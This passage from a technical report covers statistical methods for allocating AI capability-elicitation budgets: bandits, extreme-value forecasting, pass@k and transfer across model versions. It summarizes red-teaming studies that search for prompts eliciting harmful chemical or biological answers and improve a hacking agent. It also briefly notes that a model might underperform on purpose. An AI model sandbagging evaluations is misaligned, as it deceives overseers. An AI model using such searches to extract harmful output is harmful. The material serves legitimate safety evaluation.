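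Carpentier and Valko's SiRI algorithm uses a formula to set how many arms to try, based on the number of runs and on β, which is larger when near-optimal arms are rarer. It pulls each of those arms once, then uses upper confidence bounds to divide the remaining runs. With 3,840 runs, the formula gives 8 arms if β is 0.5, 62 if β is 1 and nearly 500 if β is 1.5. Halving the simple regret takes about four times as many runs when β is below 2, but 16 times as many when β is 4. Carpentier and Valko proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

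An evaluator rarely knows β. *Adaptive Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits* (Pilliat, 2025) gives a method that does not need it. At step t, the method draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and rounds t^U down to a whole number Z. If fewer than Z arms exist, it creates a new one. Otherwise, it tests whichever of the first Z arms has the highest upper confidence bound. At step 100, the chance of creating a new arm is 48% if there are 10 arms and 15% if there are 50. The method recommends the arm with the highest lower confidence bound, which guards against lucky scores.

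These models assume that trying a new arm uses no more of the budget than pulling an old one again. That is roughly true of prompts written by a language model, but not of scaffolds built by hand. Pilliat notes that finding an arm in the top 2% takes on the order of 50 draws of new arms, however accurate the tests are. Writing 50 prompts would take 50 expert hours, while building 50 scaffolds would take 1,000.

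The evaluator therefore needs a more modest goal for scaffolds. *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence* (2018) sets an adjustable one, which is to find an arm whose mean is in or near a chosen top fraction of the reservoir. If scaffolds were random draws, five of them would have a 41% chance of including one from the top 10%, and it would take 29 to raise that chance to 95%.

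The evaluator must also decide when to stop creating options. The rule in *Infinite Arms Bandit* (2018) is to try new arms until the best one so far passes a fixed threshold. That rule is designed to maximize total winnings, but the Pandora's box index gives the evaluator a similar threshold if the price of opening a box includes the cost of building the option. Suppose a new scaffold is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, with a standard deviation of 8 points. If its test were exact, the expected improvement would be 3.2 points for $2,100, or about $660 a point. On the same assumptions, a prompt with a standard deviation of 3 points would cost about $170 a point.

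The reservoir is probably not fixed, since a team usually tries its best ideas first. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *Bandits with Dynamic Arm-acquisition Costs*, studied a reservoir of good and bad arms in which the chance of drawing a good one falls over time. They proved that the average loss per pull can shrink to zero only if these chances add up to infinity. If the t-th idea has a 1/t chance of being good, the sum grows slowly but without limit. If the chance is 1/t², an endless search finds only about 1.6 good ideas on average.

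Ideas can also improve as the team learns from failures, so revising an old option may be better than inventing a new one. *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* (2026) describes fluid search, a method for automated research that combines revision with a bandit. It keeps several chains of work, each with a current version that a language model tries to improve, and uses an upper-confidence rule to choose which chain gets the next test. An evaluator could start one chain for each scaffold, so that a promising scaffold gets more revisions and the others still get some.

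### Allocating 100 hours and $10,000

Suppose the evaluator has 100 expert hours and $10,000 of computing. Each new option has a random effect on the pass rate, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points for prompts, 6 for tools, and 8 for both scaffolds and fine-tuning recipes. The evaluator tests each option separately with 60 runs, keeps the best of each kind if it seems to beat the starting configuration, and combines the options kept. For now, assume that their effects are additive.

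Test noise reduces the gain because the option that looks best may not be the best. If σ is the standard deviation of the true effects and s is the standard error of a test, the evaluator can expect to get a fraction

σ / √(σ² + s²)

of the gain that exact tests would give. With s at about 6 points, that is 45% for prompts, 71% for tools and 80% for scaffolds and fine-tuning.

| Plan (100 hours each) | Computing cost | Expected gain |
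|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts | $10,000 | 3.4 points |
| 5 scaffolds | $500 | 7.5 points |
| 3 scaffolds, 2 tools, 10 prompts | $1,500 | 10.7 points |
| 2 scaffolds, 1 tool, 1 fine-tuning recipe, 15 prompts | $5,900 | 11.0 points |

The plan with only prompts does worst because 60 runs cannot reliably separate prompts that differ by so little. Writing 20 prompts and giving each 300 runs would use the same amount of computing, save 80 hours and raise the expected gain to 4.2 points. The mixed plans do better because returns diminish within each kind of change. The first scaffold adds 2.6 points on average, but the fifth adds only 0.8.

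The two mixed plans are too close to rank using these assumed figures. Fine-tuning costs more money than any other change, but it can still be worthwhile here because the evaluator has money left over and no hours. If training cost $9,000 instead of $4,000, the last plan would go over budget.

The combined effect of several changes often differs from the sum of their separate effects, as in the earlier example of a debugger that helped one scaffold and hurt another. The last plan leaves $4,100 to check for this, which is enough to test the old and new scaffolds, each with and without the tool and fine-tuning, in all eight combinations on 300 tasks each.

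Some expert time may be better spent judging options than building them. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses "elicitation" differently, to mean drawing out an expert's opinion. At each step, its algorithm either tests one design or asks an expert which of two designs is better, whichever offers more value per unit of budget. If a specialist can compare two scaffold plans in ten minutes, asking first could save 20 hours of building the worse one, as long as the specialist's guesses are better than chance.

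### Eight GPU-hours on hacking tasks

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of improving an agent on the same budget of 8 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, which cost less than $36. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open model, and had no help from people or stronger models. The team tested it on 36 hacking exercises from a competition for high-school students and kept 54 others for development.

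| Method | What changes | What 8 GPU-hours allow |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Nothing | Up to 33 attempts of 20 steps |
| Longer attempts | The limit on steps | 5 attempts of 50 steps |
| Prompt refinement | The model revises the prompt after each failure | Up to 15 attempts |
| Self-training | Fine-tuning on the model's own successes | 7.1 hours of training and testing, then up to 3 repeats |
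| Workflow refinement | The model rewrites its scaffold | About 2 hours per new version, then up to 3 repeats |

The starting agent solved 58% of the test exercises in a single attempt. When attempts could be repeated, prompt refinement did best, raising the success rate by more than 40% relative to that baseline, to above 81%. Part of this gain comes from retrying, because the baseline allows one attempt while the improved figure includes success on any attempt. But prompt refinement also beat plain repetition, so pass@k from identical attempts can understate what an attacker could achieve.

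Gains were smaller when the agent had only one chance, as it would on a real system that locks it out after a failure. Lengthening attempts used the least compute but stopped helping at 40 steps, after 2.5 GPU-hours. Self-training on only 33 successful transcripts improved results on new exercises but used most of the budget. Training for twice as long made the model's attempts more alike, so repeated attempts helped less. Workflow refinement found better scaffolds, although the scores of successive versions varied widely.

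With only 8 GPU-hours, fixed overhead puts fine-tuning and scaffold search at a large disadvantage. A larger budget would spread that overhead over more attempts and could change the ranking. The team also picked each method's best setting using the test exercises, which may have inflated the gains.

The experiment also suggests that automation can greatly reduce fixed costs. Each new scaffold cost about $9 in computing, compared with the 20 expert hours assumed above. At that price, the evaluator can treat scaffolds more like prompts and test many of them.

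Newer studies of automated search, including the tests of SAGE and Artemis described earlier, also report gains, but they do not compare changes to prompts, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning under a single budget. Published figures on how much fine-tuning improves the strongest current models are hard to find.

### How evaluators choose what to try

METR (2024) recommended starting with basic fine-tuning and the best available scaffold and tools, then reading transcripts to decide what to fix. It sorted failures into three groups. *Spurious* failures have an easy fix that works on almost any task, such as fixing a bug that cuts off the instructions. *Real* failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. *Tradeoffs* have an easy fix for one set of tasks that might hurt performance on others.

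The evaluator corrects every spurious failure, even during the final test. For the other two groups of failures, the team tries to make improvements on development tasks. It can stop after addressing every major type of failure, or after addressing the top five causes if new ones keep appearing. METR described these recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

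A bandit method that uses only scores, such as successive halving, will drop a good scaffold that fails because of a formatting bug. An engineer who reads the transcripts can fix the bug in minutes. Teams should therefore fix bugs before they start eliminating options.

In its example protocol, METR also suggested a computing budget for each run of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. For a task that takes a person eight hours at $100 an hour, that is at least $1,600 per run. The $10,000 in the example above would buy six such runs, too few for any of the adaptive methods to compare configurations.

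AISI's checklist for elicitation experiments includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study, preventing test answers from leaking into development and fixing egregious failures. Researchers record negative results as well as positive ones so that colleagues do not repeat the work. Those records could also help with allocation by showing how widely past results from new scaffolds or prompts have varied, which was an assumption in the calculation above.

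No evaluator appears to have publicly reported using bandits or Bayesian optimization to divide an elicitation budget. Neither METR's guidance nor AISI's summary of its protocol mentions them. The closest examples are academic, such as Srinivasan and Menzies's tests of successive halving on agents and Xue and colleagues' cost-aware bandits. Evaluators publish few details of how they search, so some may use these methods privately.

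### Matching a realistic misuser

Companies' safety policies promise thorough elicitation in general terms. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists "full capability elicitation" among the themes that early policies shared. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against risk-management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation, a category much broader than elicitation, was 17%. The paper found many commitments too vague for outsiders to judge whether a company had kept them. Some policies have since changed. For instance, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for external review of the company's risk reports, which could let outsiders question its elicitation.

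Developers who sign the EU code of practice commit to matching the elicitation abilities of relevant misusers and the scaffolds and tools that customers are likely to use. The European Commission lists prompt engineering, scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning among the techniques to consider, but gives no rule for dividing effort among them. Signatories must also provide enough computing for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower scores. They also commit to minimizing the risk that a model underperforms on purpose. Every method here assumes that scores reflect the configuration, and deliberate underperformance would break that assumption.

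To match a particular misuser, an evaluator can give the search that person's budget. Someone with a weekend and $36 could not afford the mixed plans above, but could afford any one of the five methods that Wei and colleagues tried. Once a developer publishes a scaffold or the weights of a fine-tuned model, a misuser avoids the fixed cost of building it and pays little more than the cost of the runs. An evaluation meant to represent a low-budget misuser should therefore include the strongest public scaffolds and fine-tuned models, even if that person could not have built them.

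## Searching for the highest result instead of the best average

Most of the methods described so far rank configurations by their average scores, so they can discard the one that would work best for a misuser who can make many attempts.

Suppose each run of a long task earns a score for how far the agent got. Configuration A's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5. B's have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15.

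| Number of runs | Expected best score, A | Expected best score, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 64.2 | 62.7 |
| 4 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| 10 | 67.7 | 73.1 |
| 100 | 72.5 | 87.6 |

In a single run, B scores lower than A about 74% of the time. From four runs on, B has the higher expected maximum.

The same can happen with pass/fail tasks, as in the earlier example of an attacker with ten attempts. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. Suppose A always solves the same 3 of 10 tasks, while B has a 10% chance of solving any task on each attempt. A's pass@k is 30% for any k. B's is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 27% for three attempts, 34% for four and 88% for twenty.

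In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a reversal like this between two small open models. They sent each model 313 harmful requests. With few samples per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but the order changed after about 1,000 samples. After 10,000, Llama had answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once, compared with 64% for Qwen.

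### Estimating pass@k

If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the standard estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 successes in 20 attempts, pass@5 is 44.7%. Putting the observed 10% rate into 1 − 0.9⁵ gives 41.0%, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

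The evaluator has to calculate pass@k for each task before averaging, because tasks differ in difficulty. If every task has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts solve 65% of tasks and 100 attempts solve nearly all of them. If the chances instead follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 4.5, the average is still 10%, but ten attempts solve only 45% of tasks and 100 attempts solve 80%, because many tasks have a chance close to zero.

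*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this kind of distribution to forecast pass@k for far more attempts than the evaluator has made. It reports better accuracy than earlier methods, such as fitting a straight line on logarithmic scales. Allocating more of the attempts to difficult problems improved the forecasts further.

Repeated attempts leave money for fewer tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of error in an average pass rate. With M tasks and N attempts at each,

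variance = (τ² + s²/N)/M,

where τ² is the variance of the true success probabilities across tasks and s² is the average variance of a single attempt. Suppose the average success probability is 30% and τ is 0.3, which makes s² 0.12. Running 400 tasks once each gives a standard error of 2.3 points, but running 20 tasks 20 times each gives 6.9. The second plan can measure pass@20, which the first cannot, but it is a much weaker guide to tasks outside the sample.

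### Extreme regret and ExtremeHunter

Carpentier and Valko, in *Extreme bandits* (first published in 2014), studied how to divide n runs among several arms so as to obtain the highest single result. They measure a search by its *extreme regret*:

extreme regret = maxₖ E[best of n results from arm k] − E[best result of the search],

where E means the expected value. With A and B from the table and 100 runs, spending everything on B gives an expected best of 87.6. A search that settles on A because of its higher mean gets 72.5, an extreme regret of about 15 points. Splitting the runs evenly gives about 83.8, a regret of only 4 points, because the expected maximum of a bell curve rises slowly with extra runs.

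Carpentier and Valko's own algorithm, ExtremeHunter, is for scores with *heavy tails*, where results far above the average are uncommon but not vanishingly rare. Their examples include surges in network traffic. They assume that for large x, the chance of a result above x is approximately C × x^(−α). With α = 2, doubling x cuts the chance to a quarter. The expected best of n results is then about

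(Cn)^(1/α) × Γ(1 − 1/α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A smaller α means a heavier tail. A hundredfold increase in runs multiplies the expected best by 10 if α is 2, but only by about 3 if α is 4.

ExtremeHunter works as follows:

1. Run every arm a set number of times.
2. Estimate α and C for each arm from how quickly its high results thin out. If 40 results exceed some threshold and 10 exceed 2.72 times that threshold, α is about ln(40/10) = 1.39.
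3. Take optimistic values of both, within their margins of error, and calculate the expected best result over the whole budget.
4. Run the arm with the highest value, update its estimates and repeat.

As the budget grows, the extreme regret becomes negligible compared with the best arm's expected maximum. This guarantee requires every α to be above 1 and the user to supply a limit on how slowly the tails approach the formula. That limit cannot be learned from the data.

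In *Max K-armed bandit*, Achab, Clémençon and colleagues (2017) proved a tighter bound on the regret and showed that a simpler method, ExtremeETC, also achieves it. ExtremeETC makes one round of estimates, then spends the rest of the budget on the option with the best estimate. They also tried setting every result below a high threshold to zero and then using an ordinary bandit method that maximizes the mean. This can work well, but choosing the right threshold requires some knowledge of how much the tails differ.

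### Comparing maxima fairly

Comparing each arm's highest result avoids the tail formula but favors arms with more runs, because they have had more chances at a high score. One lucky result can also decide the comparison.

*Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (Bhatt, Li and Samorodnitsky, 2021) proposes Max-Median, a method that corrects for unequal numbers of runs. If the least-tested arm has m runs, the method represents an arm with N runs by its result ranked N/m from the top, rounding up. For example, it compares the best of 10 runs on the least-tested arm with the fourth best of 40 runs on another. It usually runs the arm with the highest of these results, but sometimes picks one at random, less often as the search goes on. Bhatt and colleagues proved that it eventually favors the right arm if the chance of a result exceeding x falls either exponentially or as a power of x, and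 the user doesn't have to specify which.

*Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (Baudry, Russac and Kaufmann, 2022) introduces the *quantile of maxima* (QoMax), which limits the influence of a lucky result. QoMax divides each arm's results into equal batches, takes the highest result in each batch and then takes a quantile of those maxima, such as the median, so one lucky result can change only one of the maxima. If the batches are large enough, the chance of ranking two arms wrongly falls exponentially with the number of batches. The only assumption about the tails is that, for every sufficiently high score, the best arm's chance of exceeding it is greater than any other arm's by at least some fixed factor.

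That assumption is weak, but the method needs many runs. For a total of T runs, Baudry and colleagues suggest giving each arm (ln T)² batches of ln T runs in the version that tests every arm and then commits to one. With the running example's 3,840 runs, that means about 68 batches of 8 for each configuration. Testing all 64 configurations would take nearly 35,000 runs, nine times the budget.

### What no method can guarantee

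Without some assumption about the scores, an adaptive search may do no better than equal allocation. Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2015) proved this in *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits*. For any search rule, there are K arms on which the search needs about K times as many runs as the single best arm to reach the same expected result, for arbitrarily large budgets. With 64 configurations, the search would need about 64 times as many runs.

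In the proof, every arm almost always returns the worst possible score. Better scores occasionally appear, and the better the score, the rarer it is. The ordinary scores can't be used to predict which arm will produce the next improvement, so a search can only keep trying them all. This is uncomfortably similar to a dangerous-capability test in which nearly every run fails.

The best arm can also change with the budget, as it did for A and B, and splitting runs between arms is sometimes better than using any single arm. Suppose configuration C always scores 50, while D scores 100 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. With two runs, the expected highest score is 50 for C and about 44 for D, but 62.5 for one run of each. Extreme regret compares a search with the best single arm, so even a search with no regret could miss this gain.

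Random search needs no such assumptions. As with the randomly drawn scaffolds earlier, its guarantee depends only on the number of draws. If scores are exact, the best of 59 draws has a 95% chance of being in the top 5%, though the top 5% might still contain nothing dangerous.

### Scores with a ceiling

The guarantees for ExtremeHunter, Max-Median and QoMax apply to scores with no upper limit. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, and a pass/fail result is either 0 or 1, so neither has a heavy tail. When scores have a ceiling, any search that keeps trying every arm will eventually have almost no extreme regret. This is why Nishihara and colleagues counted runs instead of measuring extreme regret.

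On a single pass/fail task, the configuration with the highest average is also the most likely to produce a success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which increases with p. An evaluator testing one simulated attack that either succeeds or fails can therefore use ordinary best-arm identification. The configuration with the best average and the one most likely to produce the highest result can differ when a score averages over several tasks or gives partial credit.

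*Put CASH on Bandits* (Rezaei Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger, 2025) examined how scores were distributed in a related search. Each arm was a type of machine-learning model, and each pull tested a new group of settings for it. An evaluator might instead use scaffolds as arms and test a newly written prompt on each pull. Scores clustered just below each arm's maximum, with a long tail of poor results rather than good ones. Arms with higher means did not always have higher maximums.

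Their method, MaxUCB, runs the arm with the highest value of

best score so far + (a × ln t/n)²,

where t is the total number of pulls, n is the arm's own number and a is usually 0.5 for scores between 0 and 1. After 200 pulls, an arm with a best score of 0.80 from 20 pulls gets 0.82. An arm with a best score of 0.70 from 5 pulls gets 0.98 and goes next. On four collections of tuning problems, MaxUCB had the best final results overall. A version of QoMax and an ordinary upper-confidence rule did worst, and Max-Median started well but fell behind.

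MaxUCB works because each arm often produces scores close to its maximum. That could be true of prompts that differ only in wording, but not if one prompt in a thousand elicits an ability that the others don't. MaxUCB also treats each score as exact, so with noisy pass rates it would favor arms that scored high by chance.

Rare successes are hard to find with any of these methods. If a configuration succeeds once in 1,000 runs, a 60-run test has a 6% chance of including a success. Even a configuration with a 4.9% success rate has a 5% chance of failing all 60 runs, though it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts.

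### Rewards that carry more information

An evaluator can estimate each task's success probability from repeated attempts and use pass@k as the score in successive halving, where k should match the number of attempts a misuser could make. With only one attempt per task, the evaluator cannot distinguish a configuration that always solves the same few tasks from one that occasionally solves any given task.

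On a long task, the evaluator can use progress as the reward. In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack, the evaluator could rank configurations by how many steps their best 10% of runs complete. A high quantile like this depends less on one lucky run than the maximum does. In Rezaei Balef and colleagues' tests, a method that compared high quantiles was the only one besides MaxUCB to clearly beat a single search across all the model types.

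For single answers, the reward can be the probability that the model produces a particular output. This probability is informative even when every answer in the test was harmless. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls it the *elicitation probability* of a prompt and uses it to forecast how a model would respond to many more prompts than the study tested.

### Forecasting from a small sample

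Extreme-value theory describes how the highest results in a sample change as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues use it to assume that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the highest elicitation probability expected among those prompts.

Suppose an evaluator has tested 1,000 prompts. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴, so the size of the exponent shrinks to two thirds, from 6 to 4, when prompts become ten times rarer. Applying that factor twice more, to reach one in 100,000, gives 10^(−1.78), so the forecast for the best of 100,000 prompts is about 1.7%. If the second measurement had been 10^(−4.5), the forecast would have been 0.3%. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest results, so it still depends heavily on a few prompts.

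The team tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with Claude models from 2024. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, the team forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the results.

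Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a budget on a cheap model that could write many attack prompts or a stronger one that could write fewer. Based on a small sample from each, the forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

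Measuring a very small probability by repeated sampling takes many samples, so Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed answer. Angell and colleagues estimated the total probability of all harmful answers. They altered a model's internal activity to make it more harmful, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If half of the altered model's answers are harmful and those answers have an average weight of 0.0002, the original model's probability of harm is 0.01%. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's parameters.

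They then used these estimates to predict the worst case among new prompts. If a share q of prompts has a probability of harm above some level, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds that level is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.1% and 1,000 prompts, the chance is 63%. They tested this on 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, and results from 30% of these prompts predicted the worst case among the other 70% well.

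Both studies mainly measured how often safeguards fail on single requests, and neither tested agents on long tasks. They give little evidence about whether the same pattern would predict an agent's rare successes at hacking.

### When a searcher chooses the next prompt

These forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. They suit a developer who wants to know what millions of ordinary users will encounter. They could also suit an evaluator who has a language model write 100 prompts without feedback and wants to know what 10,000 more would produce.

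The assumption that attempts are independent fails when a searcher learns from each result. Suppose each rewrite of a prompt changes its score by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 100 independent rewrites gains about 2.5 points on average. If the searcher instead works in ten rounds, each time making ten rewrites of the best prompt from the previous round, the same 100 rewrites gain about 15 points. Real gains would shrink as the prompt improved, but a forecast based on independent rewrites would still be too low.

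Changing the scaffold, adding a tool or fine-tuning the model creates a new distribution of scores. Testing a thousand prompts without a debugger gives no information about the tail of scores with one. Jones and colleagues limited their claims about misuse to attackers who do not adapt. An evaluator concerned with determined attackers therefore needs to search directly, and can use forecasts to estimate what repeated sampling would add to each configuration found. Jones and colleagues also point out that direct search can find a behavior too rare to matter in ordinary use, or miss a common one by searching in the wrong place.

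### One success and a reliable success rate

A single genuine success proves that the model can do the task in that configuration, however many failures came before it, but it is weak evidence of how often the model will succeed. With one success in 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 0.03% to 5.4%, so an attacker might need anywhere from about 18 to about 4,000 attempts on average.

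The success also has to be real. If a grading program wrongly passes one run in 1,000, a search of 3,840 runs will produce about four false successes from a model that cannot do the task. Someone should read the transcript of any success that supports an existence claim.

To claim that a configuration is reliable, an evaluator needs repeated successes from that same configuration. Twenty successes in twenty runs support a success rate of at least 86% with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate of at least 95% at the same confidence takes 59 successes in a row. These should be new runs, because the runs that led the evaluator to choose the configuration overstate its success rate.

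*Pass^k*, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, measures this kind of consistency. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 simulated office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once, but only 11% every time. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average pass rate, 66.5%, and solved 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared combinations of models and scaffolds on coding tasks. Requiring success on all three attempts instead of at least one cut scores by a factor of two to three.

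The relevant measure depends on what a failure costs the misuser. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of alerting the defenders and ending the attack. A configuration that succeeds with probability p on each attempt will succeed before that happens with probability

p/(p + (1 − p)d).

For configuration B, which has a 10% chance on every task, this is 53% if d is 10% and 18% if d is 50%. Configuration A succeeds on the first attempt on 30% of tasks and never on the others, so its figure is 30% for any d. B is therefore more dangerous than A when d is below about 26%.

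If no run succeeds, the evaluator can put an upper limit on the success rate, but only for the configurations and kinds of task tested. Someone who can fine-tune the model for misuse might still succeed at tasks that the original model failed on every attempt.

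## Starting from what worked on earlier models

Most new models replace an earlier version, and an evaluator who tested that version already has a score for each of the 64 configurations. Running the same configurations on the new model takes little extra work. In *transfer learning*, a search on one problem uses results from another.

Old scores help only if the configurations that did well on the old model also tend to do well on the new one. If the new model scores 15 points higher in every configuration, the ranking stays the same and the old scores are just as useful. They are less useful when some configurations gain much more than others, because the ranking can change. The *drift* is the standard deviation of the changes in score across configurations.

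### Testing old winners first

A *warm start* replaces the random tests at the beginning of a search with configurations that did well before. In *An Empirical Study on Ensemble-Based Transfer Learning Bayesian Optimisation*, Trinkle, Ha and Chan (2026) fit a surrogate to each of several earlier problems. They use each surrogate to predict the score of every previously tried configuration, then start with the configuration that has the highest average prediction. On eight of nine benchmarks, at least one warm-start method beat every method that started at random.

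The same idea works for prompts. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) handles a move from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o by starting a new search from the old model's best prompt and trying to preserve the parts that already work.

If the configurations that did best on earlier models do poorly on the new one, the evaluator wastes only a few tests. But the top eight may all use the same scaffold, so it is safer to start with the best earlier configuration for each scaffold.

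### What an old score is worth

An old score can also serve as the starting belief about the new one. Suppose a configuration's true pass rate on the old model was 50%, the average change is zero and the drift is 10 points. Before any new runs, the evaluator's belief about the new pass rate is 50%, give or take 10 points. At a 50% pass rate, n new runs have a variance of 0.25/n, so the old score is worth

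p(1 − p)/drift² = 0.25/0.10² = 25 new runs.

If the configuration then passes 14 of 20 new runs, the updated estimate is (25 × 50% + 20 × 70%)/45, or about 59%. With a drift of 20 points, the old score counts as only 0.25/0.20², or about 6, runs, and the same 20 new runs raise the estimate to 65%.

If all 64 configurations had old pass rates near 50%, their scores would together be worth 1,600 runs with a drift of 10 points, more than 40% of the 3,840-run budget. With a drift of 20 points, they would be worth 400 runs. At the 10-point drift, each score is worth at most 25 runs, however many times the old model was tested. A score based on only 60 old runs is worth about 18, because its own noise adds to the drift.

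The evaluator has to estimate the average change and the drift, for example by running eight randomly chosen old configurations on the new model, with 60 runs each. Suppose the changes in score have a standard deviation of 13 points. If the old scores also came from 60 runs, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points, so the drift is about √(13² − 9²) ≈ 9 points. Eight configurations are too few for a precise estimate, and the true drift could be anywhere from near zero to about 25 points. If it were 25 points, each old score would be worth only four runs.

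A good starting belief can clearly help, as Xie and colleagues found when they compared general and benchmark-specific beliefs in GittinsEval.

In Bayesian optimization, the old surrogate's predictions can replace the constant starting mean, so the new Gaussian process only has to learn how the new AI model differs from the old one. *Scalable Meta-Learning for Bayesian Optimization* (Feurer, Letham and Bakshy, 2018) describes a version for an ordered series of searches, in which each new surrogate learns the errors of the one before. This suits successive versions of an AI model.

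Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Accelerated Bayesian Optimization with Knowledge Transfer*, proved when learning the difference helps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound on regret is proportional to

√(T × (T/N + γ_δ)) instead of √(T × γ_f),

where T is the number of new tests, N the number of old ones, γ_f the complexity of the new score function and γ_δ the complexity of the difference. With 64 new tests, 640 old ones, γ_f = 10 and γ_δ = 2, the bound falls by just over half. If the new model does much better in a few scaffolds and worse in others, the difference may be as complicated as the scores themselves, and the advantage disappears.

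### Learning how alike two models are

A *multi-task Gaussian process* estimates from the data how far to trust the old scores. Its kernel, as set out in *Fast Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Hyperparameters on Large Datasets* (2016), is a product:

k((x, t), (x′, t′)) = k_T(t, t′) × k(x, x′).

Here x and x′ are configurations, t and t′ are AI models, and k_T measures how similar the two models' scores are. If both models' scores have the same variance, k_T amounts to a correlation ρ.

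Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and one configuration scored 12 points above the old model's average. If ρ = 0.8, its predicted score on the new model is 9.6 points above that model's average, with a standard deviation of 6 points. If ρ = 0.3, the prediction falls to 3.6 points above average and the standard deviation rises to 9.5 points, so the old score is almost no help in predicting the new one.

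The hard part is learning ρ from a few tests. Hvarfner, Daulton and colleagues (2026) found in *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* that, on most of their test functions, the textbook version did worse than ignoring the old data. Yet the old scores were shifted and stretched copies of the new ones, which is the easiest case for transfer.

Another experiment, covering two test functions, used two old tasks with eight tests on each. Both had a true correlation of 0.8 with the new task. The experiment varied how many of the new task's tests repeated points already tested on the old tasks.

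| New tests at old points | Average estimate of ρ | Trials with a wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0.11 to 0.15 | 7 of 10 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.43 to 0.47 | 4 of 10 |
| 8 of 8 | 0.49 to 0.62 | 1 to 3 of 10 |

If the model estimates ρ with the wrong sign, it predicts that old winners will do badly. Hvarfner and colleagues therefore recommend ruling out negative correlations, learning each task's average and spread as part of the model, and repeating some old points. An evaluator can easily repeat points by rerunning old configurations unchanged. Repeating points improved the estimates of ρ but did not consistently improve the final choices, because it left fewer tests for new points. With the other two remedies, the method performed as well as one that ignores old data on the simple functions, but not on the harder ones.

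### RGPE: weighting old surrogates by their rankings

The *ranking-weighted Gaussian process ensemble* (RGPE), which Feurer and colleagues introduced, avoids estimating correlations. It works as follows:

1. Fit a separate surrogate to each earlier model's scores, after rescaling them to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Test a few configurations on the new model and fit a surrogate to those scores too.
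3. Draw a random set of predictions from each surrogate for the configurations tested so far, and count the pairs that it ranks in the wrong order. To be fair to the old surrogates, predict each configuration with the new surrogate only after leaving out that configuration's own score.
4. Repeat the draws many times. Each surrogate's weight is the share of draws in which it made the fewest mistakes.
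5. Use the weighted average of the predictions to choose the next test, then update the new surrogate and the weights.

For example, if the previous version's surrogate wins 60% of the draws, an older version's wins 10% and the new version's wins 30%, their weights are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If the three surrogates predict standardized scores of 1.0, −0.5 and 0.2 for a configuration, the combined prediction is 0.61 standard deviations above average.

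RGPE suits new model versions because a general rise in scores does not affect the rankings. In an experiment at Facebook, Feurer and colleagues tuned eight image classifiers using data from nine earlier searches. RGPE had better results after nine tests than ordinary Bayesian optimization did after 20. The new surrogate's weight rose to 50% by the 20th test, so the old data had less influence as new data arrived.

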